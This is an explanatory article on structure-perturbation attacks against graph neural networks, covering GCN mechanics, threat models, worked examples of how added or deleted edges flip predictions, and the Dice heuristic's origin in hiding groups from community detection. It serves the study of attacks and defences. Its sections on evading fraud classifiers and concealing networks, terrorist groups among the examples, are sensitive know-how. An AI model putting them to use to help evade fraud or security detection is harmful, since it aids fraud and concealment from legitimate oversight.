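# Structure-perturbation attacks on graph neural networks: the Dice heuristic and black-box surrogate-model attacks

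## What is node classification on a graph, and what can an attacker change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data organised as a network, such as people and their friendships, web pages and their links, or scientific papers and their citations. It computes a representation of each item from the attributes of that item and its neighbours. The links are therefore part of the input, so anyone who can add or remove them can push the predictions towards a wrong answer. Since 2018 researchers have built many such structure-perturbation attacks. The simplest follow a rule of thumb, such as Dice, which deletes links within a class and adds links between classes. More elaborate attacks train a surrogate, a stand-in for a model the attacker cannot see, and use it to choose which links to change.

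### A citation network as a graph

In a graph of machine-learning papers, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. The standard experiments ignore which paper cited the other, so edges have no direction. For N papers, the adjacency matrix A is an N-by-N table in which the entry A[u,v] is 1 if papers u and v share an edge and 0 if they don't. The table is symmetric, so each edge takes up two entries. A second table, X, holds the features, with one row per paper and columns that show which words occur in its text. Each paper also has a label, or class, which here is a topic such as neural networks or probabilistic models.

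Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels of nodes in a graph. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a citation graph in which each node is a paper and its label is the paper's topic. They gave their model 20 labelled papers for each of 7 topics, which is 140 of the 2,708 papers, or about 5%. The model trained on the words and citations of all 2,708 papers, including those whose topics it had to predict.

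This kind of learning is semi-supervised because it uses both labelled and unlabelled examples. It is also transductive, meaning that the nodes to be labelled are already present during training. In inductive learning, new nodes appear after training. The transductive set-up is the usual one partly because a citation graph is a single object, and removing the unlabelled 95% of its nodes would remove most of its edges. The common benchmark graphs also assume this set-up, as *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out, and research on attacks adopted it from them.

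*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported 56% accuracy for a two-layer network that used only the features and 80% for a two-layer graph network that also used the edges. A gain like this depends on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. Researchers measure it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In a citation graph, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so the words in one paper are evidence about the topic of its neighbours.

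### The graph convolutional network

The graph network in that comparison was Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still a standard model in attack experiments. With two layers, its formula is

Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

The innermost product, X W₁, multiplies each node's features by a table of trainable weights, which condenses a long row of word indicators into a shorter row of numbers. Multiplying by Â then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The function σ, usually the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. The second Â repeats the mixing, so each node's row now draws on nodes up to two edges away, and W₂ turns the result into one score per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and Z[v,c] is the probability that node v belongs to class c.

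The matrix Â represents the graph's edges. It includes a self-loop at every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that the node's own features stay in the mixture. Its entries are scaled by degree, where the degree d(u) is the number of neighbours of u plus one for the self-loop. The entry Â[u,v] is 1/√(d(u)·d(v)) if u and v share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise.

A neighbour with few edges gets more weight than one with many. For example, a paper with three neighbours has d = 4, so its own features enter with weight 1/4. A neighbour with eight edges has d = 9 and enters with weight 1/√36, or about 0.17. A neighbour whose only edge is to this paper has d = 2 and enters with weight 1/√8, or about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own weight.

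Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to make the known labels probable by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −Σ ln Z[v, c(v)]. The sum runs over the labelled nodes v, and c(v) is the known class of v. The unlabelled nodes do not appear in the sum, but they affect it because their features and edges help determine Z at the labelled nodes.

Two-layer GCNs remain the most common choice, according to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. Deeper GCNs tend to over-smooth, which means that after many rounds of mixing, the nodes' representations become too alike to tell apart.

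### The recurring datasets

Four graphs recur in this literature. The counts below come from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) and cover only each graph's largest connected component, the largest part in which a path joins every pair of nodes. The last column is calculated from the two before it, since each edge gives a neighbour to two nodes.

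| Dataset | A node is | Classes | Nodes | Edges | Average neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | a paper | 7 | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | a paper | 6 | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | a political blog | 2 | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |
| PubMed | a paper | 3 | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 |

PolBlogs has no node features, so a model can use only the links. Datasets with the same or similar names can be different graphs. Cora-ML is a different graph from the Cora of Kipf and Welling, and their Citeseer has 3,327 nodes, while this one has 2,110. Results on "Citeseer" from two papers may therefore come from graphs of quite different sizes.

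### Who attacks, and what they change

The model under attack is called the victim model. In an example from Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, it is a lender's credit-scoring model that judges customers partly by their connections, and a fraudster fakes connections with several high-credit customers to evade it. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups of fraudsters working together in spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance, with each group trying to get its members classified as benign.

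The fraudster who fakes connections is mounting a structure attack, which changes A. The basic change is an edge flip, which adds an edge or deletes an existing one. A feature attack changes X instead, for instance by altering the words in a document. Mafi and colleagues study feature attacks. The attacker flips binary features between 0 and 1, but can change continuous features, such as those in PubMed, by any amount. The attacker can also inject new nodes, such as fake accounts, and connect them to real ones.

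Some researchers doubt that edge flips are a realistic threat. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, argue that outsiders generally cannot modify existing users or relationships in a real system but can easily open fake accounts. Choi and colleagues chose node injection for a similar reason. The objection is strong against attacks that delete citations between strangers or rewire the graph far from any account the attacker controls, but weaker against the credit fraudster, who only needs to add links to an existing account.

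Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified, such as the fraudster's own account. It is a direct attack if it alters the target's own edges or features, and an influencer attack if it alters only other nodes, which affect the target through the mixing in the GCN. A global attack, which Jin and colleagues call untargeted, tries to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes. The usual measure of success is the misclassification rate, the percentage of evaluated nodes that the victim misclassifies.

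### Before or after training

In an evasion attack, the victim model has already been trained on the original graph A, and the attacker alters the graph used for prediction while the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, so the victim learns its weights from the altered graph A′. In both cases the attacker looks for an A′ on which the victim makes as many of the desired errors as possible. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate A′ requires a new training run.

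Evasion attacks are a poor fit for transductive learning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced the Nettack attack, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued that holding the weights fixed is unrealistic in this setting, because the model trains on the same graph it has to label and so should be retrained if someone manipulates that graph. Gosch and colleagues found a worse problem. A transductive model has already had access to the clean graph, so a designer could have it store a copy and use that at prediction time instead of the graph the attacker supplies. The model would be perfectly robust with no loss of accuracy, even though it had learned nothing about resisting attacks.

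Memorising the clean graph fails as a defence in the inductive setting, where the test nodes are new. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains on one part of the graph and attacks a larger one. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates seven attacks but still uses the transductive set-up for both evasion and poisoning. Memorisation mostly threatens claims about defences. An ordinary GCN keeps no copy of the clean graph, so memorisation does not cast doubt on evasion attacks that succeed against it.

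### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and weights and can calculate how a change in the graph affects its output. A grey-box attacker cannot see the model but has the graph, features and labels it was trained on, which are enough to train a surrogate. A black-box attacker sees neither the architecture nor the weights, but papers differ on what else the term means.

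Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) noted confusion over the term "black-box" in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, and it persists. Much of it concerns whether the attacker may query the victim model, that is, feed it inputs and see its outputs. For Jin and colleagues, a black-box attacker lacks the training labels but may query. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) also defines the setting by queries, but only on some of the samples. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, built a structure attack that learns from repeated queries. Ma and colleagues allow no queries, a setting that some computer-vision researchers call "no-box". *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) rules out both queries and training labels. Choi and colleagues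 apply "black-box" to an attacker who has the original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model, which Jin and colleagues would call grey-box.

Different papers can put the same attack in different categories. Jin and colleagues class Nettack, which computes its changes on a surrogate, as grey-box, but Kohli and Sikdar list it as white-box. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) partly explains the disagreement. It treats the same gradient-based attack as white-box if the attacker takes gradients through the victim, and as "transfer-based black-box" if the attacker takes them through a surrogate. When comparing results, checking whether the attacker has the training labels and whether queries are allowed is safer than relying on the category name. Zügner and Günnemann, for example, give their attacker the full graph, all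 the features and the training labels, but no access to the victim or its outputs. This setting is grey-box, and Ngo and colleagues chose it too, as a compromise between realism and the ability to diagnose weaknesses.

### The budget, and why an edge is not a pixel

With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the whole graph. The budget, written Δ, is the greatest number of edge flips allowed:

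Σ |A[u,v] − A′[u,v]| ≤ Δ, summed over pairs with u < v

The condition u < v makes each edge count once. Studies of global attacks usually state the budget as a perturbation rate r, which is Δ divided by the number of edges in the clean graph. On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, r = 5% allows 399 flips. Gosch and colleagues give 798 changes for 5% of the same graph, which matches a count of the entries of A, where each edge appears twice. The same rate can therefore mean different budgets in different papers.

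The budget is a proxy for how noticeable the attack is. Subtle changes are easier to make to images. Pixel values are close to continuous, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the victim's error and shift every pixel by a tiny amount in the harmful direction, leaving a picture that looks the same to a person. An entry of A is either 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change to a graph is adding or removing a whole edge. People also can't check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so Zügner and colleagues added the statistical condition that the graph's degree distribution must stay nearly unchanged.

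Attackers can treat the entries of A as continuous values from 0 to 1, compute gradients, and convert the result back into whole edges. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that this can mislead an attacker because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a full flip can have the opposite effect. The gradient also treats each edge separately, although flipping two edges together can have the opposite effect to flipping either one alone. Their attack, EvA, searches directly over sets of whole flips and lowers accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. Some of that advantage may arise because EvA also targets accuracy directly rather than a smooth substitute for it.

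An attacker cannot try every possible combination of flips. Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, and each pair is a possible flip, so a budget of two flips gives about 7.8 trillion combinations. Only 7,981 of the pairs, 0.2%, are existing edges, so nearly every possible flip is an insertion.

A limit on the total number of flips also doesn't restrict where they land. The average node in Cora-ML has fewer than six neighbours, so an attacker with several hundred flips can replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes and stay within a budget of 5%. Gosch and colleagues consider this unrealistically generous, so they also limit the number of changes at each node.

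## Why does one added or removed edge alter a prediction?

Under homophily, averaging over a node's neighbours usually helps a GCN label the node correctly. But an ordinary GCN does not check whether edges are genuine, and adding or removing any edge changes which nodes go into the average.

### A worked example

Suppose we reduce the features of each node in a two-class graph to a single score, +1 for class A and −1 for class B. A one-layer model takes the unweighted mean of a node's score and its neighbours' scores, and predicts A if the mean is positive and B if it is negative.

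A class A node with two class A neighbours has a sum of 3 and a mean of 3/3 = 1. Each class B neighbour that the attacker adds lowers the sum by 1, so the mean falls to 2/4, 1/5, 0/6 and then −1/7. The fourth insertion flips the prediction. Deleting a class A neighbour also lowers the sum by 1, so two deletions and two insertions also flip it.

A class A node with 10 class A neighbours starts from a sum of 11 and takes 12 changes to flip. In general, a node whose n neighbours all share its class takes n + 2 changes. Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack the same number of changes, but the only reason they gave was that high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

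The example is about as favourable to the model as possible, since every neighbour supports the same class. Real neighbourhoods are mixed, and real scores vary in size. Whether one edge can change a prediction depends on the margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. If the sum were only 0.6, a single class B neighbour would change the prediction. Ngo and colleagues found that adding or removing one edge made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targeted nodes on Cora, depending on which of six surrogate attacks chose the edge. They picked a fifth of those targets for their small margins and another fifth for their high degrees, so these are not rates for a typical node.

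### Why insertions do more than deletions

Deletions alone cannot flip either node in the example, because they remove support for class A without adding any for class B. Even if the attacker deletes the edges to all of a node's neighbours, the node's own score of +1 remains and the mean stays at 1.

In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about real models. Removing every edge at the target at worst reduces the GCN to a classifier that uses only features, which they describe as slightly less accurate. "Slightly" understates the loss when labels are scarce, as the 24-point gap in *Deeper Insights* showed. Deletions can also flip a node whose own features are misleading. For example, a class A node with a score of −1 and two ordinary class A neighbours has a sum of +1, and its prediction flips once the edges to both neighbours are deleted.

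Insertions also give the attacker far more choice, since nearly every possible edge flip is an insertion. Some possible new neighbours will have features unusually typical of another class. In the example, adding one edge to a node with a score of −4 would take the sum from 3 to −1. Insertions are also more practical in some systems. Li and colleagues point out that a customer of an online shop can buy new items but cannot erase past purchases.

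In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) let Nettack change one edge per target on three citation graphs. Of the 424 effective attacks, 423 added an edge, and all 424 made the graph less homophilous. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer model without the ReLU, that on a homophilous graph only changes that reduce homophily can increase the attacker's loss, the measure of error that the attacker tries to raise. However, many changes that reduce homophily do no damage.

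Deletions become more useful with larger budgets. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) allowed up to twice as many edge changes as the target's degree and attacked defended models as well as a plain GCN. The strongest attacks still mostly added edges, but deletions mattered much more in attacks on single nodes than in global attacks, probably partly because some of the defended models filter out edges between dissimilar nodes.

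### The degrees of both nodes

Predictions for low-degree nodes take fewer edge changes to flip because each neighbour makes up a larger part of the average. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edge changes needed to flip a single target is usually proportional to its degree. Their global attacks, however, did not target low-degree nodes disproportionately.

The degree of the new neighbour matters too, once the plain mean gives way to the GCN's weights. The weight of neighbour v in the average of target u is 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d counts the self-loop. Multiplying everything by √d(u) does not change the sign, so the prediction for the target depends on

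x(u)/√d(u) + Σ x(v)/√d(v)

where x is a node's score and the sum runs over the target's neighbours. Suppose that the target has two class A neighbours, each with d = 4. Its total is 1/√3 + 2/√4, or about 1.58.

Suppose the attacker connects the target to class B nodes that previously had one neighbour each. The new edge raises each node's d to 3, so each subtracts 1/√3, or about 0.58, and three of them flip the target's prediction. If the class B nodes had 23 neighbours each, the new edge would raise their d to 25, so each would subtract only 0.2 and the attacker would need seven. Every added edge also raises d(u), which shrinks the contribution of the target's own features relative to its neighbours'.

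Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, turned this reasoning into a score for each possible new edge:

noise(u,v) = D(u,v) / √((d(u)+1)·(d(v)+1))

The "+1" terms account for the new edge. D measures how dissimilar the two nodes are and equals −Σ p(u,c) ln p(v,c), summed over the classes c. Here p(u,c) is the probability that a surrogate GCN gives to class c for node u. A good neighbour to add is therefore very dissimilar to the target and has few edges.

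Fang and colleagues tested the score by itself by computing it once on the clean graph and adding the highest-scoring edges, as many as the target had neighbours. This attack succeeded against a GCN on 75% of targets in Cora, 62% in Citeseer and 91% in PubMed. Nettack, which recalculates the effect of each candidate after every change, reached 90%, 83% and 97%. Dissimilarity and degree seem to account for much of an edge's harm, but some of it depends on the edges already added.

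If low degree and atypical features make a node useful in an attack, the same few nodes should work against many targets. Li and colleagues found this pattern in three gradient-based attacks. The 50 nodes chosen most often received nearly 90% of the malicious edges on Cora and about 80% on PubMed. They explain that a node with features strongly typical of one class is about equally dissimilar to every other class, so it works against targets in any of them.

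They also report that most of the popular nodes had at most two neighbours. This is weak evidence of a preference on PubMed, where 63% of all nodes have so few, but stronger evidence on Cora, where 36% do.

### Reaching a node through its neighbours

With two layers, an attacker can change a prediction without touching the target's own edges. Zügner and colleagues show this with a simplified GCN that leaves out the ReLU:

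Z = softmax( Â² X W )

W₁ and W₂ combine into a single matrix W. The entry Â²[u,v] is the weight of node v's features in the output for node u, summed over every two-step route from u to v, including routes that use a self-loop. Adding or removing an edge at one of u's neighbours changes these routes.

Indirect attacks need more edge changes, though. The example now returns to plain means and gains a second layer, which averages the outputs of the first. The target has two class A neighbours, which have no other edges. If the attacker can connect the target directly to class B nodes that each have two class B neighbours, four insertions still flip its prediction. After the fourth, the target's own first-layer output is −1/7, its two real neighbours contribute +1 each, and the four new ones contribute −1/2 each, for a sum of −1/7.

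If the attacker can instead add class B nodes only to the target's neighbours, a neighbour with k of them attached has a first-layer output of (2 − k)/(2 + k), which never falls below −1. The target's own first-layer output stays at +1 because its edges have not changed. Corrupting one neighbour therefore cannot flip the target, however many edges the attacker adds. Corrupting both can, but it takes thirteen insertions, six at one neighbour and seven at the other.

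Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, direct changes do more harm than indirect ones. Zügner and colleagues found in experiments that influencer (indirect) attacks work but need more changes than direct attacks.

A new edge can also affect a prediction indirectly through the GCN's degree weights. Any new edge at a neighbour raises that neighbour's degree, which lowers its weight in the target's average. Even an edge between two class A nodes can weaken the support for a third. As a result, a flip can affect predictions up to two edges away from either of its ends. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) proposes a way to clean up attacked graphs that accounts for this spread by checking whether a node's connections lead mainly to vulnerable nodes.

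### When neighbours usually differ in class

All of this assumes homophily, and Fang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to heterophilous graphs, in which connected nodes usually belong to different classes. Suppose a class A node has ten neighbours, all in class B. Its sum is 1 − 10 = −9, while a class B node with ten class A neighbours has a sum of +9. A model trained on such a graph can learn to classify nodes with negative sums as class A. Adding class B neighbours to a class A node would then strengthen the correct prediction, and the harmful edges would be those to other class A nodes.

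With more classes and two layers, whether a change does harm by increasing or decreasing heterophily depends on node degree. Zhu and colleagues worked out the conditions for their simplified model. On a graph with five classes, only changes that increase heterophily can hurt a target with three or fewer neighbours, just as on a homophilous graph. The same is true for a target with ten neighbours if the node at the other end of the flipped edge has six or fewer. But if that node has 20 neighbours, and fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class, adding a same-class neighbour hurts the target instead.

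The reversal happens because a well-connected node's first-layer output consists mostly of its neighbours' features. On a strongly heterophilous graph, those neighbours belong mostly to other classes, so an edge to a well-connected node of the target's own class gives the target mostly features from other classes.

Attackers may rarely need the reversed case. On two graphs without strong homophily, Nettack nearly always picked new neighbours with a degree of one or two, and never above five. Every new edge joined nodes that the GCN had placed in different classes, even though many of the pairs shared a true class. The attack depends on what the model computes from the features, not on the true labels.

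Models built for heterophilous graphs often keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. Zhu and colleagues represent this as α times the node's own features plus (1 − α) times the neighbours' mean. In the one-layer example with α = 1/2, the prediction for a class A node cannot flip, because even a neighbourhood entirely of class B only brings the output down to zero. However, neighbours can then no longer correct a node whose own features are misleading.

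*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes another design, which averages only over nodes an even number of steps away, because nodes at odd distances tend to have the opposite label. Such a model would ignore the features of a newly connected neighbour, but it would include those of that node's other neighbours, which are now two steps away.

### What retraining adds

So far the weights have stayed fixed, as in an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the altered edges also change the averages at the labelled nodes, and therefore the weights the model learns. If an attacker connects labelled class A papers to class B papers, the model trains on class A examples that have class B features mixed in. It may then misclassify a paper far from any flipped edge. Global poisoning attacks exploit this effect.

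When an attack changes one edge to target one node, the direct effect seems to be much larger than the added effect of retraining. Ngo and colleagues tested the same altered graphs on the fixed model and again after retraining. With a single flip, Nettack's misclassification rate was 27.76% on the fixed model and 32.48% after retraining, averaged over three homophilous datasets and four types of GNN. For the GCN alone, retraining raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points on Citeseer and 0.4 on PubMed.

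Some of that rise may not come from the altered edge. Ngo and colleagues chose only targets that the original model classified correctly, including some with very thin margins. A retrained model can misclassify a few of those by chance, even on a clean graph.

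## What does the Dice heuristic do?

Dice deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes, choosing at random which ones to change. This rule matches the pattern of harmful flips, but Dice began as a privacy tool with no connection to neural networks.

### Hiding a group

In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016; journal version 2018), Waniek, Michalak and colleagues asked whether the members of a group could rearrange their own links so that network-analysis software would overlook the group. They had in mind activists hiding from a hostile government, and also terrorists, because security agencies would want to understand how terrorists hide.

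The software they tried to evade was the community-detection algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Unlike a GCN, it needs no labelled examples, and the algorithms in their tests looked only at links. With a budget of b changes, Dice has two steps:

1. Remove d links between members of the group, where d is at most b.
2. Add b − d links between members and outsiders.

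Dice stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". On Facebook, a member of a community would do this by unfriending other members, then sending friend requests to classmates, neighbours or even strangers and hoping that some accept.

The reasoning behind Dice comes from modularity, a score that many community-detection algorithms try to maximise. It compares the number of links inside each group with the number expected if the same nodes were linked at random. In a network of m links, a group with L internal links contributes

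L/m − (D/2m)²

to the score, where D counts two for every internal link and one for every link to an outsider. Suppose that a group in a network of 100 links has 10 internal links and 4 external ones. Then D = 24 and the group contributes 0.100 − 0.014 = 0.086. If the members remove four internal links and add four external ones, L falls to 6 and D to 20, and the contribution drops to 0.060 − 0.010 = 0.050. Keeping the members together now adds less to the score, so the algorithm is more likely to spread them among other groups.

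In this example, a single deletion lowers the contribution by about 0.007 and a single addition by about 0.002. This comparison understates the effect of additions, because a new external link also makes placing the member in the outsider's group more attractive.

### Measuring concealment

Waniek and colleagues measured how well the group was hidden with two scores between 0 and 1, which they averaged in their tests. If the algorithm reports k communities, g of them contain at least one member, and s is the largest number of members in any one community, the scores are

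spread = (g − 1) / ((k − 1)·s)

crowd = outsiders who share a community with a member / all outsiders

Both scores are 0 if the algorithm reports the group exactly, and 1 if every community contains exactly one member along with some outsiders. For example, in a network of 12 people that includes a group of four, the algorithm might report three communities: two members with three outsiders, two members with one outsider, and the other four outsiders. The spread is then 1/(2·2) = 1/4, the crowd score is 4/8 = 1/2, and the average is 3/8.

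The 2016 paper's formula for the crowd score mistakenly sums over all communities, including those without members, so it would count every outsider and always equal 1. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (Manatova, Moriano and Camp, 2026) restricts the sum to communities that contain a member, matching the verbal description by Waniek and colleagues.

### Seven detection algorithms

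The tests covered seven algorithms: Eigenvector, Betweenness, Walktrap, Louvain, Greedy, Infomap and Spinglass. The networks included three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and several kinds of random graph. In each test, Waniek and colleagues first ran the algorithm on the unaltered network and picked the community of median size as the group to hide, so the group started out completely exposed. They then applied Dice in rounds, choosing the links at random and rerunning the algorithm after each round.

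Dice hid the group in many of these tests, but how well it worked depended on the community-detection algorithm. On average, it worked least well against Infomap. This may be partly because Infomap looks for groups in which a random walker tends to stay, rather than maximising modularity. But Walktrap also uses random walks, and Dice worked better against it.

The split between deletions and additions made little difference, so the group can choose the mix that suits it. Members may want to keep their internal links, which are real relationships, and external links need the consent of outsiders. A group that cannot find enough willing outsiders can cut more of its own links instead.

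Waniek, Michalak and colleagues report tests of Dice on 24 networks in *Supplementary Materials for Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, which accompanies the published version. Infomap was again the hardest algorithm to hide groups from on undirected networks. On directed networks, where the only other algorithm was Betweenness, Infomap was slightly easier to hide from. Dice also easily hid groups from a detection algorithm in UCINET, a commercial program for social network analysis, although that algorithm was too slow to run on networks of more than a few dozen people.

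The budgets in these experiments were generous. The 2016 tests allowed about one change per group member in total. Later tests ran one round per member, so a group of 20 allowed four changes per round could make up to 80 changes.

### From one group to every class

Zügner and Günnemann adapted Dice in 2019 as a baseline for global attacks on node classifiers. The classes take the place of the hidden group, and the attack works on all of them at once:

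1. Start from the clean graph with a budget of Δ flips.
2. Choose at random whether to delete or insert an edge.
3. For a deletion, remove a random edge between two nodes of the same class. For an insertion, connect a random pair of unconnected nodes from different classes.
4. Rule out any flip that would leave a node without neighbours or change the degree distribution noticeably.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

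The limits in step 4 are not specific to Dice. Zügner and Günnemann imposed them on every attack they compared.

Dice needs no model, gradients or training, so the attacker can prepare the altered graph without knowing anything about the victim model. It also takes little computation, because it only draws pairs of nodes at random and checks their classes. Metattack, the gradient-based attack that Zügner and Günnemann introduced in the same paper, has to score every pair of nodes, which limited it to graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

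Dice needs the true class of every node, including the test nodes whose classes the victim has to predict. Zügner and Günnemann point out that this is more information than any competing attack was given. The original version didn't have this problem because the members of a group know who belongs to it.

Dice is hard to use without the test labels. In experiments on Cora-ML, 10% of the nodes (281 of 2,810) had known labels. If an attacker had only those labels, about 1% of the edges would have labels at both ends, leaving around 80 to consider for deletion. A 5% budget requires about 200 deletions, so the attacker would have to guess most of the classes.

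Jin and colleagues call Dice a white-box attack, which is a little misleading because the attacker needs to know all the labels but nothing about the model. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) uses the name DICE for a different, better-informed attack, which adds or removes edges and then adjusts the changes using the gradient of the victim model's loss. Results for "Dice" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

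### The effect on homophily

Every flip that Dice makes lowers the graph's homophily, h. Suppose the clean graph has E edges, of which hE join same-class nodes. At perturbation rate r, Dice makes rE flips. If half are deletions, it removes rE/2 same-class edges. The other half are insertions, which add no same-class edges but bring the total back to E. The new homophily is

h′ = (hE − rE/2) / E = h − r/2

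In a graph with 10,000 edges and h = 0.80, 8,000 edges join nodes of the same class. At r = 5%, Dice deletes 250 of these and inserts 250 edges between classes, leaving 7,750 same-class edges out of 10,000, so h′ = 0.775. At r = 10%, h′ = 0.75. Reducing h′ to 0.50 would require r = 60%.

For a small budget, insertions alone lower homophily by about h·r, and deletions alone lower it by about (1 − h)·r. The r/2 in the formula is the average of these two amounts. With h = 0.80, an insertion lowers homophily about four times as much as a deletion. At r = 10%, insertions alone would lower it to 0.80/1.10 = 0.727, and deletions alone would lower it to 0.70/0.90 = 0.778.

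These figures measure accuracy over the whole graph, so little can be inferred from them about any one node. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 could come from heavy damage to a few neighbourhoods or from one stray edge at each of many nodes. Dice picks its edges at random, so its effect is closer to the second, and the loss of accuracy is modest.

### What if the attacker has to guess the classes?

Errors in the labels weaken the effect. Let s be the fraction of deleted edges that really join nodes of the same class, and t the fraction of inserted edges that really join different classes. With equal numbers of deletions and insertions,

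h′ = h − (r/2)·(s + t − 1)

Perfect labels make s and t both 1, which gives the earlier formula. An attacker with no labels might instead flip edges at random. A random edge joins nodes of the same class with probability h, so s = h. With seven classes of equal size, a random pair of nodes belongs to different classes six times out of seven, so t = 6/7. For h = 0.80, s + t − 1 is then about 0.66, so random flipping has about two thirds of the effect of Dice. At r = 10%, it lowers homophily to 0.767, compared with 0.75 for Dice.

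With only two classes, t drops to 1/2 and the random attacker achieves 30% of the effect. Knowing the labels therefore helps an attacker much more on a graph with two classes, like PolBlogs, than on one with seven, like Cora.

*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* tested a version of Dice that replaced the true labels with classes from spectral clustering, which groups items by similarity. None of the attacks in this comparison could connect nodes whose features had almost nothing in common. At r = 20% on Cora, a GCN misclassified 21.4% of nodes after this version of Dice and 21.3% after an attack that added edges completely at random. On Cora-ML, the rates were 25.8% and 24.8%.

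The near tie may be due more to Dice's even split between deletions and insertions than to poorly guessed labels. The random attack had an advantage because it spent its whole budget on insertions. On a graph with seven equal classes and h = 0.80, random insertions at r = 20% lower homophily to 0.69, while Dice with perfect labels and an even split lowers it only to 0.70. At r = 80% the gap on Cora-ML was wider, 56% against 48%, but by then the attacker has made so many changes that it is hardly the same graph.

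### Statistical traces

Dice deletes about as many edges as it inserts, so the total number of edges barely changes. Jin and colleagues compared the graphs that three attacks produced. The figures below are for Cora at r = 25%, and the last row shows a gradient-based white-box topology attack.

| Graph | Edges added | Edges deleted | Total edges | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 5,069 | 0.238 |
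| Dice | 625 | 642 | 5,053 | 0.144 |
| Metattack | 981 | 287 | 5,763 | 0.194 |
| Topology attack | 1,269 | 0 | 6,338 | 0.174 |

A defender who only counted edges would notice the topology attack, which made the graph 25% larger, and probably Metattack, but not Dice.

By contrast, Dice lowered the clustering coefficient by 40%, more than either of the other attacks. This coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same node are also neighbours of each other. Papers on the same topic often form triangles of citations, and deleting an edge within a class can break several of them. An edge added between two random papers from different classes rarely completes a new triangle. At r = 25%, Dice also left the lowest coefficient of the three attacks on the other two graphs that Jin and colleagues tested, reducing it from 0.171 to 0.107 on Citeseer and from 0.320 to 0.168 on PolBlogs.

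Smaller budgets change the coefficient less. At r = 5% on Cora, it was still 0.217. A defender would also need to know the clean value, since 0.144 is not suspicious in itself. It is not far below the coefficient of the clean Citeseer graph.

Dice also raised the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Nodes with the same neighbours have identical rows, and random flips make such rows differ. The rank rose only from 2,192 to 2,271 on Cora, but on PolBlogs it rose from 1,060 to 1,216, close to the maximum of 1,222, the number of blogs.

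Dice can change the degrees of individual nodes even when the total number of edges stays stable. If it picks edges uniformly, deletions mostly affect well-connected nodes, which have more edges to lose, while insertions are spread about equally over all nodes. At r = 25% on Cora, a paper with 50 same-class neighbours would on average lose at least six edges and gain about half an edge. Dice therefore tends to flatten the degree distribution, the kind of change that Zügner and Günnemann's limit restricts.

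### A version for single nodes

Regol, Pal and Coates (2020), in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks*, used Dice as a targeted attack, with a parameter β setting its severity. For a target with n neighbours, the attacker removes βn of its edges at random, rounded up, and connects it to the same number of random nodes from other classes. The target's degree stays the same, but each disconnected neighbour loses an edge and each new one gains one. This version drops the rule that deletions must stay within a class.

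In the one-layer example from the previous section, a class A node with five class A neighbours has a sum of 6, and replacing a class A neighbour with a class B one lowers the sum by 2. With β = 0.5, the attacker replaces three neighbours and the sum falls to 0, which is on the decision boundary. With β = 0.75, the attacker replaces four and the sum falls to −2, which flips the prediction.

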